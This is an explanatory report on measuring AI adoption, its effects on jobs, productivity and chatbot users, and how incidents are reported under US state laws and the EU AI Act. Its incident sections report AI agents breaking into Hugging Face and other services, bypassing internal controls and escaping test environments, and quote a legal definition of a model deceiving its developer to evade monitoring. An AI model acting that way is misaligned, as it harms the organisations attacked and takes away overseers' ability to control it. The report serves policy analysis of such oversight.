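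The OpenAI study covered only consumer accounts and left out those that companies buy for their staff. Anthropic includes business requests made through its programming interface, but these often cover only one step of a process. The company may see a request to summarise a complaint, but not whether an employee read the summary or a program automatically refused a refund.

Neither company can see its competitors' users or most use of open-weight models. Adding up the users that each company reports would not give an accurate total, because a person who uses three companies' chatbots would be counted three times. The logs also don't show outcomes, so measuring effects on jobs and productivity requires other data. For example, a conversation in which a student asks for an explanation can look the same whether the student learns from it or copies it into an essay.

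Percentages can also hide growth. If programming falls from 40% of 100 million conversations to 30% of 200 million, the number of programming conversations still rises from 40 million to 60 million. Conversation counts are also becoming less informative, since one conversation may be a quick question and another an agent's whole day of work. Allen suggests studying how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, people use and what they pay for them. Token counts measure computing activity better, but an inefficient agent can use many tokens and accomplish little.

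### Options for better data

The cheapest improvement is for statistical agencies to ask the same questions. Economists at the St. Louis Fed want the American and European surveys to become more alike. A common set of questions could cover any use in the last two weeks, the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and for which tasks. Some governments already ask for more than a yes or no. The British survey *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covers the share of staff using AI, how often firms use it and what they spend on it.

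However, changing a question to match another country's breaks the agency's own time series, and a fixed list of technologies goes out of date. An agency can preserve its series by giving a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few survey rounds. Comparing the two halves within each industry shows the effect of the wording. With 20,000 responses and a rate near 25%, splitting the sample widens the margin of error from about 0.6 points to 0.8, so the agency can keep its trend with little loss of precision.

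Governments could also ask developers for regular usage reports in a common format. Each report might give the number of active users, total use, a breakdown by country and task, and the error rates of the classification, with consumer and business products shown separately. Officials would get figures within weeks instead of waiting a year for a survey. Companies may object that rivals could learn which markets are growing, though a statistical agency could address this by publishing only combined totals. Under a voluntary scheme, companies could stop reporting when the figures became embarrassing, while a legal duty would raise the disputes about cost and compelled disclosure described earlier. Even complete reports from every large developer would miss the use of open-weight models, so governments would still need surveys.

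A third option is to link survey answers to usage records. This could show, for example, whether nurses who say they rarely use AI actually use it every day. Agencies could later compare the nurses' use with changes in their pay or hours. OpenAI's researchers did something similar on a small scale, linking the usage of about 130,000 people to data on their jobs. They worked in a secure computing system that released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

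Linking needs people's permission, and those who agree may not be representative. If heavy users make up 20% of a population and 60% of them agree, while only 30% of light users do, heavy users will be a third of the linked sample. An agency can correct for this if it knows the true share of heavy users from another source. Privacy is a harder problem, because the linked file would combine people's jobs and incomes with their private requests, and a leak would do more harm than a leak of either source alone.

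Access to developers' data would let outside researchers study questions that developers have no reason to pursue, such as how often a chatbot gives poor advice to people on low incomes. The European Union already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers certain data. Under a similar arrangement for AI, researchers could send their analysis to the developer's secure system and get back only totals.

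Totals can still reveal what individuals asked about. If one table shows 100 users in a town asking about bankruptcy and another, with one person removed, shows 99, then that person asked about bankruptcy. A minimum group size does not prevent this. Differential privacy prevents it by adding a random amount to each total. When each person can change the total by at most one, a common method is to draw the amount from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, the published total is within about 6 users of the true one 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters in a total of 10,000 but could make a total of 10 useless. Each further question a researcher asks also weakens the privacy protection.

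People can also donate their conversations. The WildChat project collected about a million chats by offering free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to publish them. Any researcher can study and recheck this kind of data without the developer's approval. But people who know that strangers will read their messages are likely to leave out the uses that regulators find hardest to observe.

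## Measuring the effects on jobs, productivity and users

Usage records might show that a company's accountants began using AI in March and that the company then hired fewer accountants, but not how many it would have hired without AI. Economists call that number the counterfactual, and the effect of AI is the difference between it and the number the company actually hired. Nobody can observe the same company with and without AI at the same time, so researchers estimate the counterfactual, usually from other people or companies. Each method depends on an assumption about why the comparison is fair.

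### Ways to estimate what would have happened

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI. If they assign 1,000 workers by coin flip, the two groups should be alike in skill, motivation and everything else, apart from random differences whose likely size the researchers can calculate. If the groups' results differ by more than that, AI is probably the cause. This assumes that people follow their assignment, that nobody drops out for reasons connected with AI, and that one group's use of AI does not affect the other. The last condition fails if workers with a chatbot share its answers with colleagues without one.

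Governments cannot randomly give AI to half of all occupations. Researchers can instead compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, where exposure means how much of the work AI could do or help with. Brookings describes several studies that combine exposure ratings with employment records. The usual estimate is a difference in differences:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the less exposed group

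If employment falls by 4% in exposed occupations and rises by 3% in the others, the estimated effect is −7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before AI arrived, but they cannot check whether the groups would have continued to do so without it.

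The comparison also works only if AI does not affect the less exposed group. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and AI leads five people to move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers. The exposed group seems to have fallen 10 percentage points behind, although total employment has not changed.

A third method, staggered adoption, compares organizations that adopt AI at different times. If one hospital introduces AI in 2024 and a similar one waits until 2026, the second hospital's results in 2025 suggest what would have happened at the first without AI. This works only if the timing is unrelated to anything else that affects the results, which is often not true of companies. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How different uses of AI shape labor demand*, found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 were already larger and more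 productive than others. Their employment and sales rose after adoption, but firms like these might have grown faster anyway. Statistics Canada (2026) associated productivity gains at Canadian adopters with investment in innovation and broader digital change, so AI may not explain all of those gains.

Firms that have already adopted AI can also be a misleading comparison group. Suppose AI adds another 10 units to a firm's annual output each year after adoption. When a second firm adopts AI, its output rises by 10 units, but so does the first firm's, and comparing the two increases shows no effect from AI.

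Researchers often have to guess which firms use AI. In a study that AI World describes, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. The method would miss a firm that only bought chatbot subscriptions for its staff.

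### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

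Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before the coin flip and then measuring how long it took.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The slowdown may be specific to those tools and to people who already knew their code very well. The error in self-reports matters more widely because many surveys ask workers how much time AI saves them.

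A larger trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

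The main difficulty was finding people willing to work without AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

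As an invented example, suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and saves 5% on the other 60. The true average saving is 23%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of about 11%. Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Working time has become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task, so they had trouble saying how long the task took. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

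METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials where everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer might sign up, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Surveys are easier to run. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart from early 2026 in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. The 2025 trial gives strong reason not to take such figures literally.

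### How large a trial has to be

A common rule gives the number of tasks n that a trial needs in each group:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies, and δ is the smallest effect the trial should reliably detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up, which assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

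Some tasks take minutes and others take days, so researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the time. On that scale a 10% change is about 0.1. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the trial needs 16 × 1² / 0.1² = 1,600 tasks in each group. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, pay alone for the two groups would be $960,000. Detecting a 5% change would take four times as many tasks.

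With about 123 tasks in each group and the same standard deviation, METR's first trial could have reliably detected only a slowdown of about 43% or more. Becker and colleagues made the trial more sensitive by adjusting for the developers' forecasts of how hard each task was. If forecasts explain 64% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.6, and a trial needs only about 580 tasks in each group to detect a 10% change. METR's confidence interval for the slowdown, 2% to 39%, is about as wide as a standard deviation of 0.6 would produce.

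### From faster tasks to a more productive economy

A trial measures the effect of AI on the tasks in the trial. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his essay with Kapoor, matches a type of measurement to each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for models, such trials for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later changes in how people work. The slides also show how a large time saving on some tasks can raise overall productivity only slightly. If people use AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and it saves a quarter of that time, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

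Even that gain may not raise the company's output, because a programmer who finishes early may have to wait three days for a colleague to review the code. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found limited productivity gains so far, though firms expected larger ones within three years. The firms' own judgements could be as mistaken as the developers' were.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes tracking each industry's productivity on a fixed set of tasks, adjusted for quality and compared with a baseline from before AI. That would help separate real gains from changes in the kind of work people do. But agencies would need records of how long the tasks took before AI, which are hard to reconstruct once nearly everyone uses it.

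### What has happened to young workers

Several studies in 2026 compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records from the company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

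Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers in 2022). Most of this gap came from reduced hiring, so 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

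They describe these as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, partly because the groups had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Suppose employment of young workers in exposed jobs would have fallen behind by 2% a year even without AI. It would then have reached about 102 instead of 110, and the gap that might be due to AI would be 13%.

Education also complicates the result, because the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for graduates. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

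Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original result in 2025. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they adjust for both and has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which neither explanation predicts.

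*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. For ages 21 to 29, it fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that this amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that reported heavy AI use did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

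A large fall in hiring most affects people who never get a first job, and it can leave employment almost unchanged if fewer workers also leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and each year 200 join and 200 leave. If hiring falls by 28%, to 144, and departures fall to 150, employment drops by only 6, or 0.6%.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, used the country's monthly household survey of the labour force. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew by about 5% among people aged 15 to 29 and 10% among those aged 30 to 49. In the younger group, growth did not differ significantly between the occupations AI seems most likely to replace and other occupations.

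| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Bergeaud and colleagues | Mehdi and Frenette |
| Data | Payroll records of ADP customers | Permanent hires in over 1,500 occupations | Household survey |
| Young workers | Aged 22–25 | Aged 21–29 | Aged 15–29 |
| Comparison | Two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three | Most exposed occupations with the least exposed | Exposed jobs that AI is less likely to complement with other jobs |
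| Outcome | Employment | Permanent hires | Employment |
| Result | 19% gap | Falls of 28.3% and 7.5% | No significant difference |

### Why the studies can disagree and all be right

The French figures give a gap of about 22% when calculated in the American way, since 71.7 is 22% below 92.5. The French gap is in new contracts and the American gap of 19% is in the number of people employed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, even though they are close.

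The wider Canadian age range could hide an effect on recent graduates. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a quarter of young workers, a 19% gap among them alone would appear as a gap of about 5% in the whole group. A survey with a margin of error of 6 points could easily miss it, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a gap. Mehdi and Frenette did find that the number of coding professionals under 30 had stagnated while coding jobs grew overall, which resembles the American pattern.

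The groups of occupations also differ. The Canadian category of jobs that AI seems most likely to replace includes both retail salespeople and software engineers, so a fall in one could offset a rise in the other. The American sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Trade tensions with the United States and a surge in international students also changed the Canadian labour market.

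Even within Canada, findings about AI's effect on jobs depend on the outcome measured. The Logic reports that Bank of Canada researchers compared how often unemployed workers found jobs, depending on their exposure to AI. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed workers had widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, but there was almost no difference in how often workers lost or left jobs. A newer Statistics Canada study, however, found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

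Norway is a useful test because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reported that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, since the data cover too short a period and firms' use of AI is still modest. The evidence of weaker entry-level hiring in some countries is strong enough to justify closer monitoring by regulators, but not to estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated.

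### Harm to chatbot users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people would be counted more than once.

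When something is this rare, small classification errors can greatly distort the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, and a program detects 90% of those users but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of those flagged will be false positives. OpenAI warned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

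Even a perfect count would not show that the chatbot caused the distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help, just as they might call a helpline, and the distress of most callers does not make a helpline dangerous. The chatbot may help some of these people and harm others, but the count would not distinguish between the two groups. A rising count could also mean that the service has more users, or that users have become more willing to confide in it.

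A developer can learn more by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users, but the sample again has to be large. Suppose a chatbot feature raises the share of users who come to serious harm over some period from 0.10% to 0.12%. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is about p(1 − p), where p is the average rate, so a trial needs around 440,000 people in each group to detect this increase. Few universities could recruit that many, but a large developer already has them. An effect of this size would be important, since 0.02% of 800 million users is 160,000 people.

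Researchers need to measure what happens to people, because changes in what they type can be misleading. A safeguard that responds to every mention of suicide with the same stock message might lead users to stop mentioning it, and the rate of mentions would fall without anyone being better off. Researchers could survey volunteers over time with standard mental health questionnaires or, with permission, link their usage to medical records.

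### The data that agencies lack

About 6% of businesses using AI told Statistics Canada they had reduced employment because of it, but, as Mehdi and Frenette note, the agency does not know how many workers they displaced or who those workers were. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the main American surveys either do not collect the details needed to study young workers in occupations exposed to AI or are too small to do so precisely, so their study uses data from a private payroll company. To use the staggered adoption method, an agency would also need to know when each employer introduced AI and for which jobs.

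US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

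Since March 2025, employers filing New York's required notice of a mass layoff have had to indicate whether automation was a cause. In the first months, no employer said that it was.

The federal bill has the strength of including unfilled positions, because the American and French studies found the change mostly in hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss. Its weakness is that it asks employers whether AI was the cause. A company that hired 80 graduates instead of 100 does not know for certain how many it would have hired without AI. Some managers may attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway, to make the company look efficient to investors, while others may not mention AI, to avoid bad publicity.

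Employers could more reliably report hires, departures and staff numbers by occupation and age, along with the date they introduced AI for each kind of work. A statistical agency could then make the comparisons itself. Quarterly reporting would burden small firms, so the agency could limit it to large employers and a rotating sample of the rest.

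## Recording incidents, near misses and misuse

A regulator can use employment statistics to detect a slow change across thousands of workplaces, but will learn that an AI agent broke into a company's computers last week only if somebody reports it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or a serious breach. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### What a reporting system has to settle

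*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. It finds that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two purposes call for different designs. A mechanic who fitted the wrong part is more likely to admit it to an agency that cannot impose fines, but an agency that does impose them needs the mechanic's name.

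Regulators next have to decide what should be reported. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages. Suppose an AI agent has a flaw that sometimes makes it delete the wrong files, which is a hazard. When a company lets the agent manage its customer records, the hazard becomes a situation. If the agent deletes the records and a backup restores them, the company has had a near miss. If there is no backup, it has had a harm event. Collecting reports from the earlier stages gives more warning, but staff then have to sort through many reports of flaws that would never have hurt anyone.

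In the United States, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and medical laboratories all contribute reports on pesticides, because each sees a different part of the damage. Evidence of AI incidents may be just as scattered, but Wei and Heim found that some developers had no way for users to report harm, and that some existing forms had no question about what had happened.

A tight deadline brings reports in sooner but can make them less accurate, so regulators can ask for a short first notice and a fuller report later. Once an incident is reported, someone has to find its cause and warn others who might have the same problem. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot penalise airlines. Companies join its investigations in part because they get access to what the investigators learn.

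### Databases built from news

Without official reports, researchers have relied mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database collects submissions from the public, typically based on news stories, and editors decide which to include. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search news articles and group those about the same event. Both databases are free to search and cover many countries. The European Commission (2025) wants incident reporting under its AI Act to match the OECD's framework where possible.

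An event reaches the news only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and finds it interesting. A video call with a fake finance director makes a good story. If a program wrongly rejects a thousand people's benefit claims, they may never learn that a program was involved. Suppose there are 20 incidents involving a famous AI company and 500 others, and journalists report half of the first group and 1 in 50 of the second. A database built from news reports will then contain 10 of each, so half of its entries will involve a famous company, although the true share is about 4%.

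News stories also seldom explain the technical cause of an incident, so the databases often lack the details engineers need to prevent a repeat. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, not from the companies or agencies that hold those details. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim examined also have other reporting systems.

### Who must report, and how fast

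The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, as Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain. Three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definition. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

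1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The risks in question are those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single event such as an AI-assisted biological attack.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
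4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth can apply when nobody has suffered harm, so the laws miss most near misses.

The EU's AI Act uses a different definition. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as a death or serious harm to property (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

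| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same four | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | As in New York | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
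| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2029 | Article 55 requires no public summary |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |

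The Illinois column follows the text the state Senate passed. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the dates for the signed law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives those for New York. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains the EU's one-year gap between duty and enforcement. Article 73 sets a separate EU duty for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

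A deadline's starting point can matter as much as its length. Suppose engineers find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 20 March. In New York, the report is due on 4 March. A company in California could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, so its report is due on 4 April. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority.

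On California's form, companies give only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether they were using the model internally. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Officials need that kind of detail to warn other companies. Developers who follow the code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

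None of the three states will make individual reports public. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of agency reports. It must be anonymized and leave out trade secrets, so if there were only one or two incidents, the state may have little to publish.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the law covered and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

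### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The facts emerged slowly, even though both companies spoke publicly about the break-in.

OpenAI apparently had an internal security incident involving its agents on 4 July, according to a Fortune (2026) report published a month later. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July and included more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to the police but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (The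 Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI then disclosed, according to Fortune, that its models had also broken into four accounts at four other services, which it did not name. Hugging Face meanwhile clarified that the infrastructure of another company, Modal Labs, had not been compromised, and on 30 July it corrected its account of which outside parties had been involved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that these changes were justified because the evidence had changed. A reporting system should therefore treat corrected reports as normal, or companies will wait to report until they are certain.

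Anthropic later reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Merken and Scarcella wrote in September. Outside researchers also found further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents, including the takeover of a German wiki.

### What each rule would have required

California's law was in force in July, but it is unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face breach. Nobody reported a death, an injury or $1 billion of damage, so the law would have required a report only if a model had used deception. OpenAI said the agents had bypassed its internal controls, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that the breach did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. If the law did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on the day the intrusion ended, it had until 28 July to report it. The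 reports are confidential, so the public would not necessarily know whether it did.

New York's law would have raised the same doubts about deception. If it had been in force and had applied to the breach, a report could have been due by 16 July, the day Hugging Face told the public about an attacker it could not identify. Illinois's deadline would have been the same.

The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP, a category that fits the case better than any of the American definitions. But the duty in Article 55 begins only once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI might still have had to report the part played by the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model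 was already on the European market. In any case, the European Commission could not have enforced the duty until August.

General American laws would have added little. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but this rule does not cover privately owned companies or incidents too small to matter to investors. State privacy laws require companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed, but that duty would probably have fallen on Hugging Face, the victim.

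OpenAI did file an EU report on the German wiki, but outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the incident, and a company cannot report what it has not noticed. In November, California's governor announced proposals that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly recommend in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. A simple change would be to add unauthorised access to another organisation's systems to the list of reportable incidents, even if the model was not on the market and nobody was hurt.

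### Why counts mislead

The California announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models escaped testing environments and attacked outside platforms. Part of the apparent increase since July may have come from people looking harder. A count of reports depends on how many incidents occur and on what share of them people detect and report:

reports = incidents × share reported

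Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of incidents involving AI agents one year and 90 the next. If companies reported 25% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second, the actual number of incidents fell from 200 to 180. If people also used the agents for 1 million hours in the first year and 3 million in the second, the rate fell from 200 incidents per million hours to 60. Reports rose by 80% even though the rate of incidents fell by 70%. The 180 incidents still harmed people, so a regulator needs both the total and the rate.

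To be useful, an incident rate must also be calculated against the right measure of use. For incidents during internal testing, the number and length of test runs would be more relevant than hours of customer use. Only the developers have these test figures, so regulators should request them on the incident form.

### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of incidents. Suppose one source lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The second source found 12 of the first source's 60, or 20%. If it found 20% of all incidents, its 40 imply a total of 200:

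N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the sources found 88 different incidents, so about 112 are missing from both lists. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 matches, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 120 to 265. If analysts missed three of those matches, they would count nine and estimate a total of 267.

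The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Sources that rely on news coverage violate this assumption because they tend to include the same famous incidents and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there are 550 incidents, of which 50 are famous. The first source includes 60% of the famous incidents and 6% of the others, and the second includes 40% and 4%. The lists again contain 60 and 40 incidents, and about 13 appear on both. The formula gives a total of about 180, which is about a third of the true number.

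Analysing famous and obscure incidents separately would remove this error in principle. In practice, the two lists would contain 30 and 20 obscure incidents, with only one or two in common. The estimated total number of obscure incidents would be 600 with one match but 300 with two. A better remedy is to pair a news database with a source that collects incidents differently, such as insurance claims or confidential reports from developers.

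### Learning from near misses

In 1974, a United Airlines flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots about the confusing instructions involved. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. The disaster helped persuade the US government to set up a national system for reporting near misses, which began in 1976.

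Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it has NASA, which does not regulate them, run the system. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

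NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which NASA uses to warn airlines, manufacturers and regulators about hazards. Air travel has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. NASA also cautions that the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

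A similar system for AI might have been useful in July. OpenAI's internal incident came five days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline for reporting near misses would have required a report by 7 July, while a seven-day deadline would have passed only after the intrusion began. Even the faster report would have helped only if someone had read it at once and recognised the danger.

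The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who nearly hits a hill usually knows it, but a company may run thousands of AI agents at once without anyone watching most of them, so near misses may go unnoticed. Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of developers build frontier models, and a description of an unusual model could identify its maker. A warning about a confusing runway helps every pilot, but a detailed account of how an agent got past its controls might also help an attacker. A reporting system for AI would probably have to share the full details with other developers and publish only a summary.

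One workable arrangement would have two channels. Developers would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, while staff could report near misses in confidence to an agency with no power to punish. Wei and Heim also suggest that separate purposes may need separate systems. The second channel should not shield a company that knowingly ignored a danger, just as the pilots' protection does not cover crimes.

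### What is known about criminals and states

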